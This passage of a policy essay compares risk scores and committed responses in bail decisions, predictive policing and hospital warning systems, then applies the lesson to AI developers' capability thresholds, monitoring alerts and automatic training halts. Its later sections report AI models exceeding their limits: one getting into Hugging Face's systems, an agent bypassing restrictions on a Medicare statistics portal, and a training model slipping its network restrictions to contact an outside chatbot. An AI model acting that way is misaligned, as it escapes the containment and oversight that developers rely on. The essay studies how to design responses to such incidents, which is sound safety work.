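Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law significantly changed the bail that judges set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Judges often departed from the presumption, and over time they went back to their earlier habits. As releases rose, so did the number of defendants who missed court dates or committed crimes before trial.

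Judges' incentives may explain some of this. Everyone can see who released a defendant who goes on to commit a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have done no harm. Judges therefore have an incentive to detain. The legal presumption changed their decisions for a while but didn't remove that incentive. AI developers have an incentive to release their models, so in both cases the default goes against the decision-maker's own interest.

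Perfect compliance might not have been better, either. More releases might have led to more missed court dates and more crime, and whether the liberty gained is worth that is a question of values that can't be settled with the score. The follow-through rate shows whether judges followed the legal presumption, but that presumption could have been wrong.

### Poor scores, missing responses and harmful responses

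A program like these can fail because the score is poor, because nobody acts on it, or because the action does harm. Each failure needs a different remedy, since better data won't help if nobody acts on the names, and firmer orders will make things worse if the officers' actions are harmful.

Chicago's score was weak, and the city also lacked a response to it. Of the 405 people killed in the city in the year after the list came out, three were on it, so protecting everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1 percent of the homicides. The score did contain information, since people on the list were killed at 233 times the rate of the average resident, but their risk was still only 0.7 percent over the year. Shootings are more common than killings, and 29 people on the list were either shot or arrested for a shooting, so a good response could have had more effect on shootings. The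 developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That version looks far more useful, but there is no evaluation of what police achieved with it.

When Shreveport's police department checked its model against crimes in late 2011, a square in the highest category had about a 25 percent chance of a crime in a given month, although the label implied at least 60 percent. The model tended to pick the same squares month after month, and officers looking at new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. Because the forecasts were only modestly accurate and the response lapsed, we can't tell from the trial which was to blame for its result.

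The Philadelphia experiment separates the two better, because its groups received the same kind of prediction but different instructions. The predicted areas in the control districts covered about 7 percent of the land and had 14 percent of the property crime, twice what chance would give. The software might have done better without the experiment's restrictions. It had to pick three squares in every district, even quiet ones, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

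Mohler and colleagues (2015) ran a trial that sent patrols to places chosen by either software or a crime analyst. The software's forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst's. Patrols based on the software's forecasts cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while those based on the analyst's had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of predictive policing software co-wrote the study, so its results call for some caution. Still, the trial is evidence that the quality of a prediction matters when officers do act on it.

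Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. The extra arrests for shootings in Chicago could mean that being on the list led people to violence, or that police caught more of those who were already violent. Saunders and colleagues checked when the shootings took place to tell these apart. They had dates for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those five shootings came after the list. The proportion was similar among people who weren't on it, which counts somewhat against the idea that the list caused violence, but five cases are too few to be sure.

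### Acting firmly on a biased score

If a score is biased, people who ignore it may be doing some good, and a rule that forces them to act on it will spread the error to every case. This is a serious objection in Chicago, where the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, says the databases disproportionately covered people of color. The inspector general notes that the people with scores matched the demographic makeup of people arrested in the city. That explains the pattern but doesn't excuse it, because a model built on arrests reproduces any bias in whom police arrest.

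The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so someone acquitted of a violent crime still had a higher score because of the arrest. Acting firmly on the scores could make this error grow. If officers watch high scorers more closely and arrest them more often, the new arrests raise their scores at the next update, whether or not they have become more dangerous.

Chicago's written orders set few definite consequences, and one of them was harmful. People whom police notified under the social services program because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had never been convicted. The inspector general warned that this may have effectively punished people for crimes that no court had found them to have committed. The order would have done more damage if the department had applied it reliably to everyone with a high score.

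The damage an inaccurate score does depends mostly on the response to it. If Chicago had committed to detaining all 426 people for a year, it would have locked up 417 whom police did not arrest for a shooting in that time. If it had committed to offering each of them a caseworker, most of the offers would have gone to people who would never have been shot. This would have cost some money but done little harm.

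Leaving the response open did not protect people in Chicago from the score's errors. Without specific orders, officers used a list of likely victims to find suspects, wrote scores into arrest reports and passed them to prosecutors. A person wrongly on the list could not know which of these would happen. The inspector general recommended a policy that states the information's purpose and permitted uses, and limits access to those who need it. A committed response can include such limits. For example, it can require an offer of help within a week and forbid anyone to use the score in a charging decision.

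Kentucky's presumption limited the damage in another way, by using low and moderate scores as a reason to release people. A wrongly low score led to a release, while a wrongly high one left the judge to decide much as before. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. This is only weak evidence against the fear that tying decisions to a score must widen these disparities, because judges so often departed from the presumption.

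The objection has less force for AI models, because when a model is wrongly flagged, its developer loses revenue and its users lose access or have to wait, but nobody is jailed. The burden could still be unfair, for instance if a filter against biological weapons blocked legitimate researchers who had no way to get vetted. A developer can lift a restriction within days of finding the mistake, though, so committing to a restriction is much safer than committing to an arrest.

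## Hospitals that gave warning scores with and without a staffed response

Patients on ordinary hospital wards often have abnormal vital signs about a day before they die or need intensive care, and staff sometimes miss these signs, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Hospitals therefore score patients' vital signs, and many also keep a team ready to respond when a score is high. Some hospitals have used scores without a team, or with a team that ward staff seldom called. The hospital trials are far larger than those in policing, and several are randomized.

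### A score with its response attached

NEWS2, the standard score for adult patients in England's National Health Service (NHS), has a response for every result. Under *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017), a nurse measures a patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each reading scores from 0 if normal to 3 if very abnormal, and the nurse adds up the scores, plus 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. For example, in the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), 12 to 20 breaths a minute score 0, 21 to 24 score 2, and 25 or more score 3.

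The table follows an invented patient on the day after abdominal surgery, with the points in brackets.

| Reading | 8 a.m. | 1 p.m. | 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 108 (1) | 104 (1) |
| Pulse | 94 (1) | 96 (1) | 112 (2) |
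| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.6°C (0) | 38.4°C (1) | 38.6°C (1) |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A second chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), sets out what staff must do. If the total is between 1 and 4, a registered nurse must assess the patient and decide whether to check her more often or call for help, and the next readings are due within four to six hours. At 1 p.m. the patient's total is 6. For any total of 5 or more, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by someone competent to make it, and repeat the readings at least every hour. By 2 p.m. her total has passed 7, and *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) requires a response team that includes people with critical care skills, such as managing an airway.

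No single reading in the table scores 3, so someone looking at only one of them might not have worried. If one scored 3, the nurse would have to inform the medical team even if the total was low.

The response chart specifies who acts and what they do, but it gives a number of hours only for the next readings. It requires only that the assessment be "urgent", so a hospital must decide how many minutes "urgent" allows before it can measure its follow-through rate.

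### Emergency teams that nobody called

Australian hospitals tested a similar arrangement years before NEWS2. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to set up emergency teams and 11 to carry on as usual. Ward staff could call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse was below 40 or above 140, the patient's systolic blood pressure was below 90, or they were seriously worried about the patient. The hospitals had four months to prepare before the six-month trial.

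Staff at the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. They called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Hospitals with teams had a combined 5.31 cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

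The 30 percent only approximates a follow-through rate, because it leaves out patients who met the criteria and recovered on the ward, and it doesn't measure how soon the call came. Specialists use the term "afferent limb failure" when a patient meets the criteria and staff call late or never. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found it in 22.1 percent of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. Staff called for every patient in that sample, so the figure excludes patients for whom they never called and should mainly reflect late calls.

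Suppose both rates applied at one hospital. Of 100 patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff would call the team for 30, about 23 of them in time. The hospital could correctly report that 78 percent of its calls were on time, that it called the team for 30 percent of these patients, or that it called in time for 23 percent. Only the last figure is close to the follow-through rate. Even 30 percent is far below the 65 percent that the invented AI company needed for its test to beat holding every model, although a hospital can't treat every patient as an emergency the way the company could hold every model.

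According to *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, the failure can happen when staff don't notice abnormal signs, don't record them or don't act on them. The review adds that nurses' seniority and experience may affect how often and how late they call.

MERIT is weak evidence against emergency teams because most of the patients who went to intensive care with clear warning signs never saw one. The trial was also too small for such rare events. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, which made a difference between them harder to find. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports fewer deaths at one hospital that had prepared for 12 months and where staff made 48.7 calls per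 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. We would expect this if the teams work when staff call them, but results from one hospital's surgical patients aren't enough to show that they do.

### Alerts with someone assigned to answer them

Computers can now calculate a score every hour from a patient's electronic record. This helps staff notice and record deterioration but does not ensure that they act on it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes an attempt by Bedoya and colleagues to automate an earlier version of NEWS. Ward nurses largely ignored the score, clinicians were frustrated by the number of alerts, and neither intensive care admissions nor deaths changed.

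Adding a team doesn't guarantee success either. A randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent alerts to a rapid response team. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients with alerts had shorter stays than those without, but similar rates of transfer to intensive care and of death in the hospital.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, set up a much fuller response to its alert. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates a patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and issues an alert if that chance is 8 percent or more. Ward staff don't see the score. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative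 care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff meet the program's standards. The rapid response nurses work around the clock and have no regular patients of their own.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8 percent died within 30 days where the program was running and 20.4 percent where it was not. After adjusting for patient differences and trends over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the risk of death with the program was 0.84 times the risk without it (95 percent interval, 0.78 to 0.90). Deaths did not rise among ward patients who never reached the threshold, so there is no sign that the program took care away from them.

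Kaiser randomized only the order in which the first three hospitals joined and chose the order of the other 16 on practical grounds, so this was not a randomized trial. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the program began. The researchers looked for changes in vital signs, treatments and care directives that might explain the lower mortality, and found nothing consistent. They couldn't tell exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when, so they couldn't calculate a follow-through rate. They also can't rule out that a broader change in hospital culture lowered mortality.

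### Scores that led to more care without better results

The clearest example of a score with no prescribed response comes from general practices in South Wales. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, studied PRISM, software that estimated each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the following year. The PRISMATIC trial covered 32 practices with about 230,000 patients. All the practices got the software, in a random order, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting.

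Practices received two hours of training, a handbook and support from two local doctors. The training suggested home visits, appointments and team reviews for people at high risk, but the researchers did not specify how or when practices should use the scores. Staff logged in to the software an average of 8.1 times per practice. Most practices printed lists from it, mainly to qualify for payments that the Welsh health service offered for identifying and managing the 0.5 percent of patients at highest risk.

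Emergency admissions rose by 1 percent, emergency department visits by 3 percent and outpatient visits by 5 percent. Care cost £76 more per patient per year, although the software itself cost 11 pence per patient in its first year. The researchers found no difference in death rates. Patients who answered a survey reported slightly better physical health but were slightly less satisfied.

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores and payments together alerted doctors to unmet needs and lowered their threshold for sending people to the hospital. The health service had also planned to give practices more access to community teams but never did. A doctor who found a frail patient near the top of the list may have had few options other than the hospital.

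Some of the data doesn't fit this explanation well. Among the riskiest 0.5 percent, the number of days on which doctors recorded any activity fell by about eight per patient per year. In the two riskiest groups, estimated admissions rose on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to people with very many admissions, but fell slightly in plain numbers. The trial also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the payments, because practices had no duty to identify high-risk patients for the payments until they had the software.

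Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have a similar record. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial with 6,030 patients. An NHS summary reports that within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients with alerts had died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent of those without. The alerts changed care a little. According to Physician's Weekly, they led to more urine tests, blood tests for kidney function and documentation of the injury.

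At two of the six hospitals, both non-teaching, 15.6 percent of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6 percent of those without. The difference is large, but with six hospitals and several ways to group them, it could be due to chance. If it is real, its cause is unclear. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that extra information is always harmless.

In an earlier trial, the alert system paged the patient's doctor and pharmacist within an hour and sent a link to treatment guidelines. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that visits to the linked website did not go up, referrals to kidney specialists did not rise significantly, and patients did no better. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* argues that alerts may not work on their own, and cites better results from programs that combined them with a set of treatment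 steps and staff teaching.

The results seem to depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomized trials of kidney alerts, seven of which reported benefits to patients, while three randomized trials found less benefit or possible harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found that alerts did not reduce deaths, although fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. Kaiser's result is larger and its analysis more careful than most, but its study was also non-randomized.

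### Alert fatigue

Staff who get many false alarms learn to ignore alerts, including the ones that matter. Because of this effect, called alert fatigue, false alarms do harm beyond the time each one wastes.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on its wards, 20 of whom will deteriorate today. A sensitive score flags 14 of those 20, along with 98 patients who will be fine. A stricter score flags ten of the 20, along with 20 patients who will be fine. If staff answered every alert, they would reach more deteriorating patients with the sensitive score. But if they answer 40 percent of its alerts and 90 percent of the stricter score's, they reach about six deteriorating patients with the sensitive score and nine with the stricter one. To reach nine with the sensitive score, they would have to answer 64 percent of its alerts, which would take 72 visits, compared with 27 for the stricter score.

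Kaiser accepted a trade of this kind. At its threshold, the model catches only 49 percent of deteriorations and generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The remote nurses also screen the alerts before ward staff hear about them. Because the score predicts deterioration up to 12 hours ahead, staff have time to check a doubtful case before responding. In this respect the score works like an alert threshold for an AI model.

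Fatigue can't explain every case. The Welsh practices rarely opened the software, so it hardly overwhelmed them. Kidney alerts changed what doctors ordered without making patients healthier. In those cases staff responded to some extent, and either the response or the choice of patients was wrong.

### A colored icon that seemed to save lives

The strongest evidence against the need for a new staffed response comes from a trial in the northeastern United States. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual. *Nature Medicine* later published the results.

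CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' behavior to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require. Everyone on the patient's team sees the predicted risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. The icon updates every hour and doesn't interrupt their work. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

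NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital in the units with the icon and 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death was 36 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 22 to 47 percent. Average stays fell from 173 hours to 158. The risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care was 25 percent higher, which suggests staff were acting on the icon.

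The effect on deaths is harder to judge because the preprint counts a death only if it was the first serious event in the patient's stay. This leaves out anyone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there later. At the adjusted rates, the units with the icon had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more unexpected transfers to intensive care. The benefit would disappear only if nearly all of those extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely, but if some did, the true reduction in deaths is smaller than 36 percent. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, and the pandemic delayed the trial at one of the two health systems.

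CONCERN had some response behind it, because the hospitals already had procedures for deteriorating patients and staff on duty to carry them out. The icon showed doctors what the nurses already suspected. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center) quotes Rossetti as saying that the system makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. A score like this may need no new instructions when a trained person already believes the warning and only has to convince a colleague.

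*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* describes the plan for another randomized trial of a display, which had a different result. Staff on cardiology wards saw how patients' risk was changing, based on continuous monitoring of their heart and breathing, and were trained on the display, but patients did no better. Clinicians moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the researchers had to drop these patients from the analysis, which weakened the trial. Sicker patients tended to end up in beds with displays, so clinicians apparently valued the information.

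### What goes with action

A named responder has the most support of any feature. Some hospitals have gone further than Kaiser and no longer leave the ward nurse to decide whether to call. In Seoul, a computer activated the emergency team directly when a score was high enough. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that the team got involved sooner and that patients' outcomes improved.

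Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it began sending abnormal vital signs to a response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, found that resuscitations at a Saudi hospital fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days after a similar change. Both studies compare one period with another, and benefits in non-randomized studies often shrink or disappear under randomization, as in the kidney trials.

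The effect of spare capacity is harder to isolate, because hospitals that name a responder usually also free up that person's time. Kaiser's rapid response nurses had no other patients, while the Welsh practices never got the community teams they expected. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. A small hospital that used the same alert but gave the calls to a nurse with a full ward would be running a different program from Kaiser's.

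Staff also tend to act on alerts more often when false-alarm rates are low, though the evidence is mostly that staff ignored alerts with many false alarms. None of these trials set a high alert threshold on some wards and a low one on others to see which alerts staff answered.

The evidence for deadlines is the thinnest. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes one. If a patient's reading stayed abnormal for ten minutes, the system alerted the patient's nurse. It sent a reminder if nobody acknowledged the alert within 15 minutes, and alerted the senior nurse after 30. Under such a rule, somebody else learns of a lapse within half an hour and becomes responsible for the problem. But a nurse can acknowledge an alert by pressing a button, without treating the patient.

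### When the score and the response change together

Most of these programs introduced a new score and a new response at the same time, so a good result could be due to either. Scores vary a lot in quality. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six of them on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, a machine learning model, performed best, but NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, beat the other two AI scores. One of those, EDI, gave a median warning of one hour at its high-risk threshold, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART.

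Yet hospitals may get good results even with a mediocre score. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a New Jersey health system that updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes with a deterioration index (EDI). The system alerts a rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk category, and a study there linked the program to fewer deaths. If this is the same index, the team may have made up for a weak score, or the hospitals may have improved for other reasons.

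CONCERN might be the reverse case, where a better score helped people who already knew how to respond. Its developers say it can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. How much of a response a hospital needs depends partly on how early the warning comes. With two days' notice, an ordinary ward round may be enough, but one hour's warning is of little use without a team that can come at once.

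A trial could separate the effect of the score from the effect of the response by giving every ward the same score but only some wards a dedicated responder, as the Philadelphia experiment did with police cars. None of the hospital trials here did this. Escobar and colleagues' questions for future research include how much the model and the care that follows it each contribute.

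## Writing a response that can be carried out

Kaiser's program assigned a nurse to answer alerts and gave that nurse no other patients. An AI developer can make the same decisions before it tests a model. It has to write down what triggers the response, what action follows, who takes it, by when, and with what staff and money. It also has to specify what happens if nobody makes a decision, who may override the action, and who must hear about it.

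### A trigger that people can recognize

A good trigger is one that anyone with the test report and a calendar can check, such as "The model scores 44 or more on this test, or staff have not run the test by March 1." "The model has become dangerous" is a poor trigger because colleagues can disagree about it for months. The date matters because a company could otherwise avoid the trigger by not testing. METR found that early frontier safety frameworks set the timing and frequency of tests.

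Finding a suitable test is harder. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies often ask which tests can stand in for each dangerous capability. Models were also getting good at tasks that take a human researcher most of a day, so a model's failure on a test was becoming weaker evidence of safety. For models that might automate AI research, Painter suggests triggers may have to depend on how people use the models, or on reports of incidents.

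### Placing the alert threshold

An alert threshold has to leave enough time to prepare. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones. In the beta version of its safety framework, OpenAI planned to forecast risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures".

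The invented company that restricted access to its model had a threshold of 60 and believed danger began at 80. Suppose its best model's score rises by 5 points a month and safeguards take four months to build. The company tests every two months, and each result can be up to 6 points too high or too low.

While staff build the safeguards, the score rises by 20 points. A model can also cross the alert threshold the day after a test, and nobody will find out for two months, which adds 10. Finally, the test may read 6 points too low. The alert therefore has to be at

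80 − (4 + 2) × 5 − 6 = 44

In the worst case, a model's test result is just under 44 but its true score is almost 50. By the next test the true score is almost 60, so even a reading 6 points too low triggers the alert. Staff start building the safeguards and finish four months later, just before the true score reaches 80. With the company's original threshold of 60, the true score could be 76 by the time a test result crossed it. The danger would begin within a month, and the safeguards would be more than three months late.

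The alert has to move if the assumptions change:

| Situation | Where the alert has to be | How late safeguards can be if it stays at 44 |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 44 | Not late |
| Progress doubles to 10 points a month | 14 | 3 months |
| Safeguards take a year to build | 4 | 8 months |
| Both | −66 | 11 months |

The negative number means no alert would be early enough. Even a model that scored zero would reach 80 before the safeguards were ready, so the company needs to have started building them already or expect a halt.

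More frequent testing helps only a little. If progress doubled and staff tested every month, the company could set the alert at 24 instead of 14. Constant testing would allow an alert at 34, because most of the lead time goes into building the safeguards. But if the company had prepared enough in advance to finish the safeguards in one month, it could keep the alert at 44 despite the faster progress, even while testing every two months.

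The company may not notice that progress has doubled. If two tests two months apart show a rise of 10 points, and each can be off by 6, the true rise could be anything from −2 to 22. Progress could therefore have stopped or be as fast as 11 points a month. After ten months, a measured rise of 50 points would narrow the range to 3.8 to 6.2 points a month. Until then, the company should plan for faster progress than its best guess.

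With the alert set this low, the safeguards will be ready about two months before anyone needs them if the test is accurate and the model crosses the alert midway between two tests. That seems a minor drawback, but the formula also assumes steady progress. If a new training method added 30 points at once, a model could go from 43 at one test to 83 at the next. The company needs a response it can carry out immediately if that happens.

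### Choosing an action

If the rule names no action, a trigger leads to a discussion. "Appropriate safeguards" has much the same problem, because staff still have to work out what is appropriate after the result is in, with the launch approaching. The main options differ in cost and in how easily the company can undo them:

| Action | Cost to the company | Ease of reversing it | Harm it leaves possible |
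|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Staff time and computing | Nothing to reverse | Any, if the model stays in use meanwhile |
| Restricted access | Lost users and revenue | Within days | Misuse by approved users, or by thieves |
| Delayed release | Lost sales, perhaps to rivals | At any time, but the lost weeks are gone | Accidents inside the company |
| Halt to training | Idle researchers and slower progress on later models | Staff may have to start the run again | Misuse of models that already exist |

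A halt needs better evidence than a minor, reversible action, but it takes effect almost immediately, so it can have a higher trigger. With no building time, the formula gives 80 − (0 + 2) × 5 − 6 = 64. The company can therefore start building safeguards at 44 and stop training at 64 if those aren't finished. Because the tests are infrequent and inexact, it will sometimes stop earlier than necessary.

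More testing is the easiest action to agree on, but it is also the easiest to abuse because each ambiguous result can justify another test. The rule should therefore limit the number of repeats and restrict the model until the last test is finished.

Delaying a model's release does not reduce the danger it poses during internal use. In July 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI research model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

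OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's own account of its reaction, gives some idea of what the more demanding actions involve. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Even a short halt can waste the training already done in a long run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that after a separate incident that September, OpenAI decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

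### An owner with a deadline and enough staff

The owner should be one job title with a named deputy. If three teams share the task, each can reasonably assume that another has started. The owner also needs the power to act, because a head of security who has to ask the product chief before restricting access can only recommend it.

A deadline needs a starting point that nobody can move. If the five days begin when a committee accepts the test result, the committee can postpone them by asking for another meeting, so they should begin when the test ends. The example also allows no time for debate. If managers usually discuss a result for a month before work starts, the score rises another 5 points in that time, and the alert has to be set at 39.

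Building time also depends on how many engineers are free. Suppose the four-month estimate assumes six engineers, but three are busy with a launch when the alert comes. If the work then takes eight months, the alert should have been at 24, and safeguards begun at 44 can be four months late. The company can reserve the engineers by naming them and agreeing in advance which of their projects will stop. It can also approve the budget in advance, so that the owner doesn't have to compete for money after a bad result.

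Small companies may find this impossible. Painter recalls being told that a developer with 30 employees might have to halt its other work and move everyone to security to meet the strictest requirements. Before such a company promises to build the safeguards within four months, it should find out whether that would mean stopping everything else for that long.

Writing down the requirement can lead a company to hire some of the staff it needs to meet it. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff once leaders realized that this work could one day delay their next model. Painter's account agrees with Karnofsky's account of Anthropic and covers more companies, though METR devised this kind of policy and advises companies on it.

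### Silence, overrides and notice

If the rule doesn't cover what happens when nobody decides, the launch usually goes ahead because it is already scheduled. Under a better rule, access to the model closes automatically on the fifth day unless an authorized person has signed an override.

An override needs a signed and dated record, or it will look like a lapse. The override should also expire, perhaps at the next test, so that one sound exception doesn't become permanent.

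The hardest override to write is METR's exception, which lets a developer continue if it considers its rivals too dangerous for it to pause and it warns the authorities. Painter says companies still need to work out what this would require of them, including what counts as pressing for government action and how much they must tell the public. Until they do, a company could use the exception after doing little more than phoning the authorities.

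The rule also has to state who hears about a trigger and how soon. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company published its first reports under a new disclosure framework that month. OpenAI's later policy, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also assigns responsibility for the disclosure decision. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree. A deadline for notifying outsiders should start when the company discovers an incident, since some incidents come to light late.

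### Responses that need no new decision

OpenAI's 2026 rules for training runs show how a company can make stopping the default. Under the August version, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert when there is a sign that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But a person still has to stop the run, and three teams share that task.

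On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that an automatic shutdown failed to happen and that the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

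Eight days later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

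According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, under the guidelines the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within its time limit. This covers a sleeping engineer or a missed message, but it would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged that alert within three minutes. A stricter rule would pause the run automatically after 30 minutes, even if the alert had been acknowledged, unless someone had recorded why the alarm was false.

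The guidelines also require another staff member to write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team must answer that report. Senior reviewers, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

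Individual vetoes make it much easier to stop a bad run. Suppose each of three reviewers would independently block a dangerous run half the time and a safe one a tenth of the time. Individual vetoes would stop 87.5 percent of dangerous runs and 27 percent of safe ones, compared with 50 percent and about 3 percent under a majority vote. Real reviewers are less independent, since they read the same documents and work for the same company. The guidelines also make senior leaders answerable for a run's safety case in their performance reviews, which may help if the people who judge their performance care about more than speed.

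In November OpenAI described a central system for halting work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Depending on the risk, monitors can raise an alert or pause a job directly (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026). If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns.

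The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the run, not from the alert. A faster halt would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September if staff decided early and then struggled to stop the run, but very little if they spent most of that time deciding what to do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so staff don't have to make the decision in cases like this one.

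The automatic pauses and the halt are responses to monitoring alerts, which are about what a model seems to be doing now. The vetoes apply to the safety case for a run. None of these is a response to a capability score, which measures what a model could do, perhaps for a stranger next year. Stopping one run for an hour causes little disruption, so a company can tolerate many false alarms. Acting on a score may mean spending months building safeguards and delaying every product that uses the model. A halt can keep the danger from growing during those months, but the company still has to build the safeguards.

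### A vague commitment made testable

Suppose that the invented company has published this promise: "If our models approach dangerous capabilities in biology, we will take appropriate steps to put strong safeguards in place in good time." It could replace the promise with the following rule, which uses the figures from the example:

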